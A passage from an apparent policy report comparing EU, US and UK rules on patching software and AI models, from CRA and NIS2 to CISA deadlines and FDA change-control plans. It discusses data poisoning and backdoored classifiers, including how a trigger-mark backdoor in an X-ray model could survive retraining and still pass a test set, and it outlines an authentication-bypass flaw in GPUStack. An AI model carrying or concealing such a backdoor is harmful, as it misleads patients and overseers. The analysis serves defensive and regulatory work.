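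Now suppose the company sells no cameras and offers the classifier only through a hosted API. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance does not treat software as a product with digital elements if it runs remotely and the user only accesses it. On that reading, the Act's rules on component lists, free updates and five years of support do not apply to the API.

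They do apply if the company also supplies an app or device that cannot perform one of its functions without the API. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that needs an API from the app's own manufacturer. The rules probably also apply to a chat company whose app depends on its own hosted model, at least for the part of the service that the app needs.

If another company's camera uses the API, the service is outside the Act, because the camera's manufacturer did not develop it or have it developed. The manufacturer is still responsible for the camera's security but cannot retrain the classifier, so it has to rely on its contract, add its own protections or find another supplier.

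The hosted service may instead come under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of important services. NIS2 covers cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet, if the provider is at least medium-sized. An inference API fits this description well, although NIS2 does not mention hosted AI models by name.

National laws based on NIS2 require such a provider to manage security risks, including vulnerabilities and risks from its suppliers. After a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of the notification. An unpatched inference server is clearly a risk it has to manage. A backdoor in the classifier is a less certain case, because NIS2 protects the systems a provider uses to deliver its service and has no specific rule on poisoned training data. If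 someone used the backdoor to make the service give false answers, the provider could reasonably treat that as an incident affecting the service's integrity.

Retraining the hosted classifier raises fewer legal questions than updating the camera. The provider replaces the weights on its own server, so it has no update to distribute or to keep separate from new features. NIS2 has no test for a substantial modification, though the AI Act's test would apply if the classifier were part of a high-risk system. NIS2 also does not generally require a provider to publish every flaw it has fixed in its own service, so a provider could remove the backdoor without its customers learning that some of the answers they had received were wrong.

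If the company offered a large general-purpose model instead of an image classifier, the AI Act's duties for such models would apply whether customers downloaded it or used it through an API. At the June meeting, some members of the Commission's expert group suggested guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 interact. Such guidance would especially help companies that offer the same model both as a download and through an API.

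## Legal texts: what the United States and the United Kingdom require

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law on patching as broad as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The strictest American patching deadlines apply to federal agencies that run software. Software makers are legally required to fix their software only in certain sectors, such as medical devices. Poisoned training data is addressed mostly in voluntary guidance.

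### Deadlines for US federal agencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. It can also issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. It issued the current directive on patching, *BOD 26-04*, on 10 June 2026, replacing two older ones (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The directive exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

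Under the old rules, an agency might have had three weeks to fix a flaw. For example, CISA added a flaw in a Fortinet firewall to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* on 18 July 2025, with a deadline of 8 August. The new directive sets the deadline based on whether strangers can reach the system over a public network, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each combination of answers.

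| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the catalog, exposed system | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| In the catalog, system not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
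| Not in the catalog, exposed system | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in the catalog, system not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must follow this table from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. In September, CISA was already giving new catalog entries deadlines of three or 14 days.

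An agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet. Doing so extends the deadline from three days to 60 for a flaw that is not in the catalog but allows an automated attack that gives the attacker total control. The agency still has to repair the flaw, so the directive treats isolation as a mitigation.

Agencies may struggle to answer the four questions. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity found that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's answers on automation and control when the directive came out, though CISA says it publishes them for every CVE. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a service that provides the missing answers.

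### AI software in the catalog

Attackers have exploited flaws in several programs that help serve models, and CISA has listed these flaws. Of these programs, GPUStack is the closest to an inference server. It is open source and runs models on a group of machines through vLLM or SGLang. Lee (2026) reports in *Weekly Security Brief* that CISA added the GPUStack flaw, CVE-2026-102895, on 9 November 2026 and that agencies had until 12 November to act.

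Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* that, by default, GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many operators ran a web server on the same machine to pass on outside requests, so GPUStack treated all of those requests as local. An attacker could also add a line to the request giving a local address. Version 2.2.0 fixed the flaw.

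Updating may not be enough, because an attacker with administrator rights could already have created API keys that work from anywhere. The directive therefore requires a check for intruders in the most serious cases. In its accompanying guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, CISA tells agencies to save evidence such as the contents of memory before installing the patch, and to finish a report within 72 hours. On a GPUStack server, the check should include the models, because an administrator can change those too.

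GPUStack's developers published the flaw on 31 July, 101 days before CISA listed it. From 7 December, agencies will no longer be able to wait for a listing when a flaw lets an automated attack take total control of an exposed server. The deadline for such a server is three days, whether or not CISA has listed the flaw.

In August, CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*). It also listed the Ray flaw described earlier. On 2 September, it added the LiteLLM flaw that let strangers open a session with a made-up token, and a flaw in Starlette, a web framework. Agencies had 14 days to address these two flaws but only three days for the other five listed that day, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

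vLLM, SGLang and Ollama were still missing at the end of November from 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies CISA's catalog. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of real attacks, so their absence is mildly reassuring, but attacks on servers inside private networks can easily go unnoticed. vLLM's API also runs on Starlette, so an agency that searched the catalog only for "vLLM" would have missed a flaw in one of its parts.

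### Weights, and models that agencies rent

The directive identifies catalog entries by CVE, so a backdoored model without a CVE cannot be in the catalog. CERT/CC's definitions refer to control over "the behavior of the software", which a backdoored model could perhaps fit. Partial control includes a low random chance of total control, which fits the agent backdoor that worked in about 2% of tries. But this reading stretches a text written for code. Three or 14 days would also be enough to swap in a clean file but rarely enough to retrain a large model.

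An agency that uses a hosted model can't repair the provider's server, so FedRAMP's rules bind the cloud provider. From 7 December 2026, certified providers must fix catalogued flaws by the directive's deadlines unless they have a valid technical reason not to. They must also assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of services that still don't follow the rules after 7 March 2027.

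These rules are more lenient about mitigations than the directive is. Under FedRAMP, a provider need not fully repair a flaw once it has mitigated it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw over the internet. This would suit flaws in models, for which a complete repair may not exist. However, a provider may be too confident in a filter.

### Medical devices: a duty on the maker

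Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes manufacturers responsible for the cybersecurity of "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Since 29 March 2023, it has applied to devices that manufacturers submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell.

The device's maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also supply updates and patches "on a reasonably justified regular cycle" for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and "as soon as possible out of cycle" for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Failing to supply updates as required is a prohibited act under the same law.

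The section doesn't specify a number of days, but FDA guidance from 2016 gives a rough idea of what the agency expects. It offers makers relief from one reporting rule if, among other conditions, they tell customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60.

Section 524B mentions software but not training data or weights. Its wording is still broad enough to cover a backdoor in a device's classifier, because the duty concerns the security of the whole device. The FDA seems to agree, since in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices it named data poisoning as a threat makers should address.

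### Agreeing on retraining in advance

A medical device maker usually needs the FDA's permission again before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Ordinary security patches rarely need this. Under 2017 FDA guidance, a change made solely to strengthen security, with no other effect on the device, probably needs no new submission. Retraining usually does not qualify for this exception because the new model gives slightly different answers.

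A predetermined change control plan offers a way around this. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the same act. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications
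- a protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken wrists in X-rays, and discovers that it misses some fractures because one hospital's training images were labelled wrongly. The company's authorised plan allows it to retrain the same type of model on corrected data from the same kinds of X-ray machine. The plan requires the new model to find at least 92% of fractures on a fixed set of test images and to raise no more false alarms than before. If the retrained model passes these tests, the company can release the update without new permission.

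The plan would not cover a model that also detects broken ankles, because that is a new use. It would not cover a different type of model unless the plan included one. If the retrained model finds only 91% of fractures, the company cannot lower the threshold to 90% and release the model. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The company could return to a good older version of the model, if it had one, or tell hospitals to stop relying on the software while the FDA reviews a different repair.

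A company that expects only to add new images might describe only that in its plan, and a repair that deletes images or returns to an earlier checkpoint could then fall outside the plan. The company should therefore include removal and rollback from the start.

Poisoning is harder to cover in the plan than honest mistakes. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the software miss fractures whenever a certain mark appears in the corner of the X-ray. If two of the 1,000 fractures in the test set have this mark, missing both lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points, so a retrained model could keep the backdoor and still pass. The company would have to add a test with marked images, and it cannot write that test into the plan before discovering the attack. The plan could, however, require the company to build a test for each data fault it finds. The test images may also come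 from the same poisoned source, in which case passing means little.

A plan allows the company to retrain but doesn't require it to, and other rules still apply. If the company releases the update to reduce a risk to patients' health, it normally has to report the correction to the FDA within ten working days.

### What the guidance says about data and models

The guidance documents refer to data and models much more directly than the binding rules do. In May 2025, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published the joint guidance *AI Data Security*. It treats poisoned data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and data drift, in which real-world data gradually stops resembling the training data.

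Most of its advice concerns prevention. It recommends that organisations record where their data came from, use cryptographic hashes to detect changes, and digitally sign each authorised revision of a dataset. Signed revisions also help with repair, since they show who changed which version and when, and let a developer return to an earlier one. The guidance recommends retraining on new data to correct drift, but the experiments with clean training data showed that this is a weak remedy for a backdoor.

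NIST's general advice to software developers is to plan a temporary mitigation when no permanent fix is ready (*RV.2*). Its 2024 supplement for generative AI adapts this advice to models. In it, NIST advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning before training on it, to consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model when choosing how to respond to a flaw, and to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or roll it back. OpenAI had to make this kind of decision about GPT-3 and GPT-4o. NIST has since worked on more detailed documents, including a preliminary draft in December 2025 that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

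The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, covers repair in the most detail. It is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for its central provisions. Developers shall provide security updates and patches "where possible", and need a contingency plan for when they cannot. Under the code, developers should also treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and repeat the security tests. A company following that advice after retraining a model to remove the effects of poisoned data would retest the whole model, not just the behaviour it meant to fix.

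The code says that discovery of poisoned public data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)", so it requires developers to document where they got the data and how they used it. For web pages, this should include the address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker controlled a website for two days in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site on those days. This helps identify the bad records, but the code sets no standard for removing their influence from the weights.

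ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles. A standard is easier for a buyer to write into a contract, but it does not bind anyone by itself.

### The UK's binding rules for connected products

The UK has binding rules for consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, such as smart speakers and home cameras. These rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and took effect on 29 April 2024. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

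The rules require a manufacturer to say how long updates will continue, but set no minimum period and no deadline for fixing a particular flaw. The maker of the camera with the poisoned classifier would have to accept a report about the patterned jacket and keep the reporter informed. Unlike the EU law, these rules would not specifically require the maker to remove the backdoor. They also define a security update as a software update, with no mention of data or weights.

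### How the duties compare

| Text | Who has to act | What triggers it | How soon | Data and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's directive | Civilian federal agencies | A flaw in a system they use | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | Not named |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | An application to the FDA, then flaws found after the sale | A regular cycle; as soon as possible for critical flaws | Not named |
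| FDA change control plan | Nobody; it permits agreed changes | The maker's decision to make a change in the plan | No deadline | Training data and retraining named |
| UK connected-product rules | Manufacturers of consumer products | Sale in the UK | Update period published at the time of sale; no deadline for a fix | Not named |
| *AI Data Security*, NIST's guidance, the UK code and the ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule says so | The organisation's own decision to follow them | No fixed deadline | Poisoned data named in all of them; NIST and the UK code also deal with repairing models |

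The binding texts that set or imply a deadline were written for software, and developers choose their own timing under the texts that discuss poisoned data. Buyers can set some of the missing deadlines themselves. A hospital or government department could require a supplier to keep the training data records described in the UK code, to say within a fixed number of days whether a reported poisoned source appears in them, and to supply either a retrained model or a clean earlier version by an agreed date.
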